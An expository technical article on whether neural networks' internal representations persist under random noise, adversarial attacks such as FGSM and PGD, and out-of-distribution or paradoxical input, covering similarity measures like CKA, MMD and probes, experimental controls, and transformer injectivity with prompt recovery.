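# Whether neural networks' internal representations survive noise, adversarial attack and paradoxical input

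## Representations, perturbations and three meanings of collapse

An artificial neural network is a function made of a series of simple steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, usually applies a non-linear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for an input is its representation of that input, which many researchers also call an "activation". Single entries in these lists seldom have a meaning a person could name, but the lists for different inputs are related in orderly ways. Photographs of dogs tend to lie near other photographs of dogs, and in language models true statements tend to lie apart from false ones. These distances, neighbourhoods, clusters and directions make up the network's representational structure. Researchers who study robustness test whether this structure persists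 when someone changes the input, for example by adding noise to a photograph, misspelling a sentence, or entering a sentence whose truth depends on itself. They often report that the structure "collapses", but they use that word for at least three different things.

### From input to representation

ResNet-18 is a small member of the family of image classifiers that *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in all. The first layer slides 64 small filters across the crop and records how strongly each responds at each of 112 by 112 places. Later layers shrink the grid to 7 by 7 places and increase the number of responses at each place to 512. The network then averages each response over the 49 places, which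 leaves a list of 512 numbers. A final layer turns this list into 1,000 scores, one per category, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The list of 512 numbers is the output of the penultimate layer, the last representation before the classification. Research on image classifiers focuses on this layer, and *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses "representation" to mean the penultimate layer unless otherwise specified.

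A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama 3 8B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model first looks up a list of 4,096 numbers for each token of the text. At every layer two components then read the current lists. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network processes each position by itself. Both add their output to what is already there, so that the list h at layer ℓ is, in the compact form that Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, give:

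h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The layers pass information to one another through it, but it does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and applies softmax to get a probability for every possible next token.

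A sentence of ten tokens therefore has ten lists at each layer. Attention in such models runs only backwards, so the list at each position depends only on the text up to that position (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). Only the last position can reflect the whole sentence. That is why Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used the residual stream at a statement's final token to represent the statement when they studied how models separate true from false.

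### Why the arrangement matters more than any one point

A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and we can learn very little from the position of one point on its own. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change how the model behaves. The rotation would change every coordinate but preserve distances and angles. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are √2 apart, and rotating them by 45 degrees moves them to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are still √2 apart. The argument is weaker for a ResNet, where non-linear functions act directly on the running sum, so the individual coordinates have some significance of their own.

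Neuroscientists reached a similar view by studying brains. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) treats a neural population's response to each stimulus as a point and argues that the geometry of these points defines the representation. The basic tool is a table of the distances between all pairs of stimuli, which shows which distinctions the population keeps and which it ignores. Researchers can compare two such tables without knowing which neuron in one brain corresponds to which in another, and they can compare a network before and after a disturbance in the same way.

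Structure can also survive in part. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, and corrected the similarity scores for chance agreement. After the correction, items still had similar neighbours across networks, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. The study did not test disturbed inputs, but a disturbance might likewise change the distances between items without changing which items are neighbours. Measuring only distances would then show damage, while measuring neighbourhoods would show none.

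According to a widely held hypothesis, a representation is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each property ("feature") that the network tracks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that networks commonly have more features than dimensions. ResNet-18 must tell 1,000 categories apart with 512 numbers, and Llama 3 8B must score about 128,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers. The directions therefore cannot all be at right angles to each other. They overlap, which is called superposition, so a change along one direction also partly registers along others.

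### Four kinds of disturbance

Random noise is the simplest perturbation. Experimenters change the input at random, without regard to the network, for instance by moving each pixel up or down by a small amount. They also add noise to the representations themselves.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make the network err while the correct answer stays the same. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The change has to be limited, since otherwise one could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. It usually caps the change to each input number (the ℓ∞ norm) and sometimes the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm). A value of ε is hard to interpret unless one knows the norm and the data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*,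 tied the budget to the precision of the data. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the full range, and a classifier should not react to differences that small. Su and colleagues later allowed 8/255 per value, about 3 per cent of the range, which is standard for the small photographs they use. For handwritten digits, where a pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, Goodfellow and colleagues used values as high as 0.25.

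The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. Training a classifier means lowering its loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. FGSM holds the network's weights θ fixed and raises the loss by changing the input x:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The sign of each entry in the gradient ∇ₓ L shows whether slightly increasing that input number would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only these signs and moves each number by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other change within the ℓ∞ budget could raise it more.

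Since the loss of a deep network curves, the gradient at the starting point soon goes out of date. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The projection Π returns any point that has left the budget to the nearest point inside it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it clips each number to within ε of its original value. Su and colleagues take ten steps of 2/255 within their budget of 8/255. Four steps in a constant direction would reach the edge, and the rest let the attack change direction. A targeted version lowers the loss for a wrong label the attacker chooses. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They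 took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better, though they could not rule out rare points with higher loss that such attacks miss.

Random noise and an adversarial attack can have very different effects even when both may change each input by at most ε. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why with a single unit that multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds up the results. A perturbation that matches the sign of every weight shifts the sum by εmn. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel, so their average effect is zero, and their typical effect is εm√n if the weights are equal in size. For the 150,528 inputs of ResNet-18, the first shift is about 388 times the second. Training on random noise also gave little protection against attack. On handwritten digits, FGSM fooled their network 89.4 per cent of the time, and 86.2 per cent of the time after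 they had trained it on inputs with random ±ε noise. Adversarial training, which uses FGSM examples instead, lowered the figure for a larger network to 17.9 per cent.

Out-of-distribution input is unlike the data on which the network was trained. It needs no attacker and has no natural ε. Translate a statement into Spanish and almost every token changes while its truth does not. For language models, whose training text is mostly unavailable, Haller and colleagues use perplexity as a stand-in for unfamiliarity. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N it is

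PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) )

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20. The substitution is indirect, because it relies on the model's own predictions, but Haller and colleagues could check it on OLMo, a model whose training text is public. There perplexity correlated strongly with how often a statement's word sequences occur in that text.

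Paradoxical input differs from all of these because there may be no correct answer for the network to preserve. A plain contradiction, such as "the door is open and the door is not open", is false. The liar sentence, "this sentence is false", can't consistently be true or false, because each value implies the other. The truth-teller, "this sentence is true", can consistently have either value, and nothing determines which. Logicians call the last two sentences ungrounded because tracing what they refer to never leads to a fact outside them.

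### Three claims under one word

Suppose a network represents each of six statements by one number. The true ones sit at 1, 2 and 3, the false ones at 7, 8 and 9, and a readout labels anything above 5 false. If disturbing the inputs moves the statements at 3 and 7 to 5, two distinct inputs have reached the same state, and no later computation on that number can tell them apart. If the true statements instead move to 1, 5 and 9 and the false ones to 3, 7 and 11, all six remain distinct, but the classes have lost separability because no cut-off divides true from false. If all six numbers instead rise by 10, only the fixed readout fails. It labels every statement false, but a new cut-off at 15 would sort them perfectly.

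Each meaning of collapse has its own literature. On merging, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard decoder-only transformer, the type to which Llama belongs, two different prompts almost surely never give exactly the same representation at the last token. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, proved a "representational collapse" in the same kind of model, in which the representations of long sequences can come so close that the computer's rounding erases the difference. The two theorems are compatible because the first is about exact numbers, before rounding. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) uses "representation collapse" for this loss of information as a text grows longer.

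Haller and colleagues use "collapse" to mean lost separability. They report that representations of truth collapse as statements become less familiar. Their evidence is a falling AUC for probes, small classifiers trained to read truth from the representations. The AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. Haller and colleagues train new probes on the altered statements, whereas most earlier studies trained a probe on one set of statements and tested it unchanged on another, where it often failed. Such a failure matters to anyone who wants to use the probe as a lie detector, but it does not show whether the network has lost the distinction between true and false or only moved it, as in the example where all six numbers rose by 10.

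The claims differ in strength. If every true statement merged with a false one, no readout could separate the classes, and if no readout can separate them, the old one cannot either. The converses do not hold. Even if inputs provably never merge, a simple probe may be unable to sort them, and a broken probe does not prove that the classes have mixed. The claim that no readout can separate the classes also needs care in practice, because an experiment tries only certain kinds of probe, and a more flexible one might succeed where a linear one fails. The network's own last layer is also a fixed readout. Every successful adversarial example defeats it, but a new readout might still recover the right class.

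"Neural collapse", a fourth use of the word, describes how a classifier's representations of each class cluster tightly around a centre late in training, with the centres equally far apart. The term does not refer to a failure.

### When persistence is a fault

A representation should change when the correct answer changes. One of the alterations that Haller and colleagues apply is negation, which turns a true statement into a false one, so a representation of truth that stayed the same would be wrong. In a copying test, Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5, a Google model, for the last element of a string of ones that ended in a single zero. When the string reached a length of about 300, the model began to answer "one". In their account, the growing run of ones left the representation barely affected by the final zero. Researchers call this fault excessive invariance, and making a network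 robust can cause it. Anyone testing persistence must therefore first judge which changes leave the correct answer the same. That is easy when a pixel's value changes by 1/255, but the liar sentence has no agreed answer to hold constant.

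## How to measure whether structure has survived

To find out how a disturbance affects a network's representational structure, researchers run the same inputs through the network with and without the disturbance and compare the resulting representations. Every measure used for this comparison ignores some kinds of change by design, however large the change. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) groups measures by the transformations that leave their scores unchanged, such as rotating all the representations together, scaling them by the same factor, or shifting them by the same amount.

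The measures can give very different results, as a small example shows. A layer has two units, and four inputs have the clean representations A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 0), C = (0, 1) and D = (0, −1). A is a true statement and B a false one. A disturbance rotates all four points by 90 degrees about the origin, so A moves to (0, 1), B to (0, −1), C to (−1, 0) and D to (1, 0). In the formulas below, xᵢ is the clean representation of input i, yᵢ is its disturbed representation, and n is the number of inputs.

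### Displacement and neighbour recovery

The simplest measure is the distance that each representation moves. Raw distances are hard to compare across networks, because one network may work with larger numbers than another. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, therefore divide the average movement by the median distance between clean points:

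normalised displacement = mean ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖ / median ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

In the example, every point moves by √2, or about 1.41, which is also the median distance between two clean points, so the normalised displacement is 1. The score does not depend on the direction of movement or on whether the points moved together. When the six statements in the previous section all rose by 10, their normalised displacement was 2, even though the distances between them did not change.

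Neighbour recovery is the share of disturbed points that still lie close to their own clean versions:

R(k) = share of inputs i for which xᵢ is among the k clean points nearest to yᵢ

Ismalej and colleagues set k to 10 and use 1,000 clean images, so random placement would give a recovery of about 1 per cent. In the four-point example, recovery at k = 1 is zero because every point has landed exactly on a neighbour's old position, as A has on C's. At k = 3 recovery is 100 per cent. A is now 1.41 from its old position, and only D's old position is farther away, so A's is among the three nearest. Recovery also depends on the number of clean points. If an experimenter adds more test images, some will fall between a disturbed point and its clean version, and recovery will drop although the disturbance is the same.

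A different neighbour measure checks whether each input keeps the same neighbours within its own set. A's nearest neighbours were C and D before the rotation, and they still are, so this measure shows no change. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends neighbour-based measures for studying local structure, but two such measures can give opposite results on the same data. Some researchers also use persistent homology, which tracks clusters and loops across a range of distances.

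### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, MMD, compares the two sets as clouds of points and takes no account of which disturbed point belongs to which clean one. It relies on a kernel κ, a function that scores how close two points are. Ismalej and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel κ(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²), which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones. They set γ from the median distance in the pooled data and compute

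MMD² = mean κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + mean κ(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2 · mean κ(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two terms are the average closeness within each cloud, and the third is the average closeness between the clouds. If the clouds have the same distribution, the terms cancel, apart from sampling error. With a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true MMD is zero only when the distributions match, as *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) explains. In the four-point example, MMD is exactly zero because the same four positions are occupied before and after, even though every input has moved to a different one.

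Researchers use a permutation test to judge whether an MMD is larger than chance would produce. They pool the clean and disturbed points, split them at random into two new groups, recompute MMD, and repeat. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the real one. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) states that the test assumes the samples are independent and, under the hypothesis of no difference, that their members are exchangeable. A photograph and its disturbed copy are not independent. Two independent samples from one distribution would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, but Ismalej and colleagues repeatedly obtained 1.000 at the smallest budgets. Each disturbed point was very close to its clean version, which made the two clouds more alike than independent samples would be. A high p-value from this test is therefore weak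 evidence that nothing moved. Swapping points only within pairs would account for the pairing.

### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment, CKA, as a way to compare networks, and researchers now use it widely. Let X be a table with one row for each clean representation, and Y the same for the disturbed ones. One first subtracts from each column its average, which moves both clouds to the origin. Linear CKA is then

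CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent description is easier to picture. For each set, one multiplies every pair of representations together (the dot product) and records the results in an n-by-n table of similarities. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when one treats each as a single long list.

In the example, each point has a dot product of 1 with itself, −1 with the opposite point and 0 with the other two. The rotation leaves these dot products unchanged. XᵀX and YᵀY both have 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and the score is 8 / (2√2 · 2√2) = 1, the highest possible.

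Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to ignore rotation and uniform scaling, because neither affects the relative distances between inputs. They did not want it to ignore every reversible linear transformation, since some can stretch one direction and shrink another. They proved that a measure that ignores all of these transformations gives the same score to any two representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, provided the inputs' representations are linearly independent. For Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 numbers per token, such a measure would be useless on any test of 4,096 statements or fewer.

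CKA can also be interpreted in terms of probes. Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that it equals the average agreement between the best linear readouts of the two sets, taken over a range of possible properties. A researcher cannot tell from that average whether one particular property, such as truth, survived.

### Frozen and retrained probes

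A linear probe scores a representation h as w·h + b, a weighted sum of its numbers plus a constant. Researchers fit w and b on clean, labelled examples so that true statements score high and false ones low. They can then test this probe unchanged on disturbed inputs (a frozen probe), or fit new weights on some of the disturbed inputs and test them on the rest (a retrained probe).

Suppose the clean probe in the example uses only the first coordinate. It gives A a score of 1 and B a score of −1. After the rotation both score 0, so the frozen probe can't separate them and its AUC is 0.5. A retrained probe can use the second coordinate, where A has 1 and B has −1, and its AUC is 1. If the disturbance had rotated the points by 180 degrees, the frozen probe would have ranked B above A, and its AUC would have been 0. An AUC well below 0.5 therefore means the distinction is still present but with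 its sign reversed.

AUC and accuracy can also give different results for a frozen probe. When the scores of all six statements rose by 10, accuracy at the old cut-off fell to 50 per cent, but AUC stayed at 1 because the statements kept their order. When a paper reports that a probe failed, readers need to know whether its direction failed or only its cut-off.

A frozen probe can still separate two classes well after a moderate rotation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) derives the loss for an idealised case in which the classes form equal, round Gaussian clouds. If the direction that separates them rotates by an angle θ, the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. If the clouds' centres start three standard deviations apart, the AUC is 0.98 before rotation. It falls to 0.96 after a rotation of 35 degrees, 0.86 after 60 degrees,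 and 0.5, or chance, after 90 degrees. In the study's distilled models, which were trained on another model's outputs, the measured rotations were 30 to 35 degrees, and the probes' scores changed by about 0.01 at most.

The gap between a frozen probe's score and a retrained probe's is a rough guide to how much of a failure comes from the representation moving. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), researchers trained a model further with a reward for coding. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score for probes refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. The paper warns that the difference between the two drops does not separate rotation from lost information. A retrained probe may also score lower because it had fewer examples or because the classes now need a curved boundary.

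*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) fitted an affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift) between representations of the same inputs before and after a change to the model, without using labels. In the four-point example, such a map would rotate the points back by 90 degrees. The study's fitted maps restored the old probe's performance in all nine cases, so the information had survived and only its position had changed. A pure rotation recovered about half of the loss, and the rest required some stretching. Under a different training method, freshly retrained probes lost accuracy too, and the paper concludes that the information itself had gone. Both this study and the previous one changed the model and kept the inputs fixed, but the same procedure works for disturbed inputs, because each can be paired with its original.

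| Measure | Score after the 90-degree rotation | Changes that do not affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised displacement | 1 (each point moves 1.41) | The direction in which the points move |
| Neighbour recovery, k = 1 | 0 | Movement that leaves each point nearest to its own clean version |
| MMD | 0 (no difference) | Inputs trading places |
| Linear CKA | 1 (identical) | Rotation, uniform scaling, a common shift |
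| Frozen probe, AUC | 0.5 (guessing) | Movement at right angles to the probe's direction |
| Retrained probe, AUC | 1 (perfect) | Any rotation, stretching or shift that can be undone |

We can't say whether structure has survived a rotation until we specify how to measure it. We can compare claims that representations are "stable" or "collapse" under some disturbance only if the claims use the same measure or we understand how their measures differ.

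### Faults of CKA

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that CKA can fall sharply when only a few points move. In the four-point example, suppose that a disturbance leaves B, C and D alone and pushes A from (1, 0) out to (10, 0). The frozen probe still separates A from B, by a wider margin than before, but CKA drops from 1 to 0.55. Their theorem gives the limit as the distance grows. If a share ρ of the points stays in place and the rest move together in one direction, CKA approaches

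ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of the fixed points‖² / mean ‖xᵢ‖² · √(effective dimension)

for ρ up to one half, where the effective dimension is roughly the number of directions along which the data vary. Because CKA centres the data, moving one point away from the others has the same effect as moving all the others away from it, so one can treat A as the fixed point with ρ = 1/4. The limit is then 1/3 · 1 · √2, or 0.47. With n points and a single outlier of ordinary size, the first factor is close to 1/n, and the score can approach zero in a large data set.

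They also tested the effect of moving a whole class. They took representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images (small photographs in ten categories) from the last layer before a network's output, and shifted some of the points in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. One linear classifier could still sort both the original and the shifted sets with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but CKA between the two sets quickly fell to nearly zero. An outlier had to move much farther than a class to have a comparable effect. The weakness matters for research on robustness because an attack aimed at one class could plausibly shift it in this way.

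CKA can also stay high when the property of interest has disappeared, because the directions along which the data vary most dominate the score. Suppose four statements have the representations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), where the first number records the topic and the second is positive for true statements. If a disturbance sets the second number to zero, each true statement has the same representation as a false one, yet CKA is still above 0.9999. Davari and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ding and colleagues on real networks, in which removing low-variance directions considerably reduced the performance of probes but hardly affected CKA.

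Davari and colleagues retrained a network to produce chosen CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy was 85.9 per cent at the start, 85.5 per cent after they made all the layers look alike, and 85.4 per cent after they made them look as different as possible. They also produced networks whose charts of CKA between layers formed a Christmas tree and a carrot, again with almost no loss of accuracy. In a separate comparison, the early layers of a properly trained network had high CKA similarity to those of a network trained on random labels and those of an untrained network, though their filters looked nothing alike.

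CKA also depends on the number of inputs. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that CKA drifts towards its maximum when there are few samples and many dimensions. This happens because random points in a space of many dimensions are nearly all at right angles to one another, so any two sets of them have nearly the same similarity table. Two unrelated sets of 100 random lists of 4,096 numbers have an expected linear CKA of about 0.98. With 10,000 lists in each set, it is still about 0.29. Real representations vary along fewer directions than random lists, which reduces the bias. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA settled by about 10,000 images, although a version that emphasises close neighbours needed about 30,000. A quick way to find the score that chance alone produces is to scramble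 which disturbed input goes with which clean one and recompute CKA.

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and saying which kind of similarity each one captures. They do not advise giving up CKA, and they note that the problematic shifts may never arise in many applications.

### When the inputs have a symmetry

CKA ignores rotations of the representations but not, in general, rotations of the inputs. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) works through a toy model whose inputs are the four points from the example above. The model has four units, each with a preferred direction, spaced 90 degrees apart. A unit's response to an input is the cosine of the angle between the input and that direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The only free parameter is the angle φ, which rotates all the preferred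 directions together.

At φ = 0, each input activates one unit, and any two different inputs have a similarity of 0. At φ = 45 degrees, each input activates two units at a strength of 0.71. Adjacent inputs share a unit and have a similarity of 0.5. A linear readout can recover the input perfectly in both cases, but the similarity tables differ, and linear CKA between the two versions on these four inputs is 0.82. A researcher could conclude from a low score that information had been lost, even though the network could still do everything it did before.

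The paper states that the equivalence holds only for tasks that respect the symmetry, meaning that they treat all directions alike. It fails, for example, when a linear probe must separate the two horizontal inputs from the two vertical ones. A linear probe can do this at φ = 0 but not at 45 degrees, where the midpoints of the two pairs coincide, so the lower CKA corresponds to a real loss for that task.

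The effect also appeared in networks that learned their own representations. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Each training run ended with its own arbitrary φ. CKA between two networks fell steadily as the difference in φ grew (a correlation of −0.91), but the quality of the reproductions did not depend on φ (a correlation of 0.03). In ResNet-18 and two other standard image models, CKA also varied with the pictures' angle of rotation. The paper does not claim that those models work equally well at every angle, and they probably do not. But its result means that anyone who uses rotation as a disturbance needs to test function, for example with a retrained probe, before treating a fall in CKA as damage.

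### Distances inside language models

Language models present a more basic problem because the size of their representations changes from layer to layer. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, a 2026 study for the machine-learning conference ICML, measured distances between prompts at successive layers. Euclidean distances generally grew with depth for meaningful prompts, unrelated prompts and strings of random tokens alike. Most of this growth came from the representations getting longer, which had little to do with what the prompts meant. Differences in meaning and topic became visible when the study used centred cosine distance instead.

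Centred cosine distance uses the angle between two representations after subtracting their common average, and ignores their lengths. The subtraction can reverse the result. The points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, so they look almost identical. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. Representations in language models often crowd into a similarly narrow range of directions. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found that cosine works well when representations are spread out, but that measures based on the rank order of the entries, or on the sum of absolute differences, do better when they are crowded.

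Growth in vector length also affects tests for merging. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) counted pairs of prompts whose representations came within fixed distances, from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁶. As the vectors grow with depth, a fixed distance becomes a stricter definition of "close", so near-merging can seem to disappear in later layers without the prompts becoming easier to tell apart. The paper warns that this growth can strongly influence absolute distances. Dividing by the typical distance at the same layer, as in normalised displacement, removes this effect.

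### Controls for a sound experiment

An attack that moves representations a long way does not necessarily reveal a weak spot, because any input change of the same size might move them as far. Experimenters should therefore compare the attack with random noise of equal size, but the nominal budget ε, which limits the change to each pixel, is a poor guide to overall size. Ismalej and colleagues measured the changes their attacks made to images of handwritten digits. At ε = 16/255, FGSM changes had an average Euclidean length of 1.33. Another attack with the same ε, which scales the gradient so that only its largest entry reaches the limit, produced changes of length 0.32. Even the FGSM changes were shorter than the 1.76 expected if all 784 pixels changed by ε, largely because many pixels were already fully black and could not go darker. Experimenters should therefore match the noise to the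 attack's length measured after pixel values are clipped to the valid range.

Comparisons between texts need to match perplexity and length. A reworded statement usually differs from the original in token count and in how familiar it is to the model, and either difference can move its representation without changing its truth. An experimenter can pair each altered text with an ordinary one of similar perplexity and length, and check whether the altered one still stands out. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures only prompts because models' answers vary in length and correctness. In the distillation study, the control was the direction for prompt length, which rotated more than the direction behind the safety probe in every model family. This showed that the rotation was not specific to safety.

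Tests should also control for the layout of the text, which can affect a probe's score. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tested frozen probes on signals that the experimenters had injected into a model's activations. In networks with random weights, the probes scored between 20.6 and 28.9 per cent on new text with numbering, and between 11.1 and 12.2 per cent on the same text without numbering.

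Retrained probes need a control with shuffled labels. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly separate almost any 4,097 points into two groups, however they are labelled, so a perfect score on the statements used for fitting is not evidence that structure has survived. Experimenters should test on held-out statements and keep all versions of a statement on the same side of the split, since otherwise the probe can succeed by recognising the statement. They should then repeat the whole procedure with randomly assigned labels. If those probes also beat guessing on held-out statements, the scores reflect something other than truth. Experimenters should also fit frozen and retrained probes on the same number of examples to make the comparison fair.

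Several random seeds are necessary because two networks with the same design and data can respond differently to the same disturbance. A seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Ismalej and colleagues applied their weakest FGSM attack to three undefended networks that differed only in their seeds, and computed MMD after projecting the data to three dimensions. The p-values averaged 0.432 with a standard deviation of 0.405, so the conclusion from a single network could have depended on its seed.

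Computing these measures on a projection can understate how much structure has survived. Researchers often compress representations to two or three dimensions to plot them, and some also compute their measures on the compressed points. Ismalej and colleagues did both with a method called M-PHATE, and also published the results for the raw representations. For undefended networks under FGSM at ε = 4/255, neighbour recovery was 100 per cent in the raw 64 dimensions and 78 per cent in the projection. At 16/255, it was 87 per cent and 25 per cent respectively. Crowding 1,000 points into three dimensions probably puts many unrelated images between a disturbed point and its clean version.

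M-PHATE also uses the pairing that the experiment is supposed to test. It links each clean point to its disturbed version before it arranges the points. The strength of each link depends on the distance between the two points relative to the average distance for all pairs. If every point moved twice as far, the link strengths would stay the same, so part of the difference between a mild and a severe disturbance can be missing from the plot.

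## What theory predicts about merging and sensitivity

A network can lose structure through merging, where two different inputs end up with nearly the same representation, or through sensitivity, where a tiny change to one input moves its representation a long way. Most of the mathematics on merging concerns language models, and most of it on sensitivity concerns classifiers.

### Why different prompts almost never merge

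A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a decoder-only transformer, treated as a function from prompts to last-token representations, is almost surely injective under certain assumptions. They assume that the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, and that every component is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. Softmax and smooth activation functions such as GELU meet this condition, but ReLU does not, because it has a kink at zero. They also assume that training starts from random weights drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and takes a finite number of gradient descent steps of size between 0 and 1.

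The proof starts with two prompts, s and s′. Let r(s; θ) be the representation of s when the weights are θ, and let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts merge exactly when h is zero. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. With a single weight, for example, h might be (θ² − 2)², which is zero at two points, and a random draw from a Gaussian has zero probability of hitting either. So finding one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out h being zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, switching off the layers separates them, because the last representation is then the token's embedding plus its position embedding. If they first differ earlier, an attention head can be set to copy the differing token to the last position.

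There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the weights that merge any one pair form a set with no volume, so all these sets together also have no volume. Training needs a separate argument, because gradient descent might move the weights towards a merger. Each step is a smooth map that can stretch and bend the space of weights but can't flatten a region into a set with no volume. The weights therefore still have a probability density after every step, and the probability of a merger stays at zero. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small modification extends the result from representations to next-token probabilities.

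The proof describes an idealised model. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* points out that the proof does not cover clipping the weights or gradients, or updating the weights at low precision. On a real computer the weights lie on a finite grid, where arguments about volume do not strictly apply. Deliberately giving two tokens the same embedding also produces a merger.

The evidence for real models comes from searches. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the representations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none closer than 10⁻⁶, their threshold for counting a pair as merged. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.62 apart. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they also took the ten prompts with the closest representations and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and none merged.

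### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues used injectivity to build SIPIT, an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from a model's representations at one layer. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, SIPIT can recover the prompt one token at a time. It runs the model on candidates for the first token until one reproduces the observed representation, then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. For a ten-token prompt and Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, this takes at most 1.3 million trials, compared with about 10⁵¹ for trying every possible prompt of that length.

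SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. Even when the representations are noisy, recovery is guaranteed if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the representations of any two candidate tokens there.

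SIPIT needs the representations at every position to recover a prompt. The theorem implies that the last position's representation alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave the problem of recovering the text from it efficiently to future work. This matters for research on truth, where probes are usually applied to only the last position.

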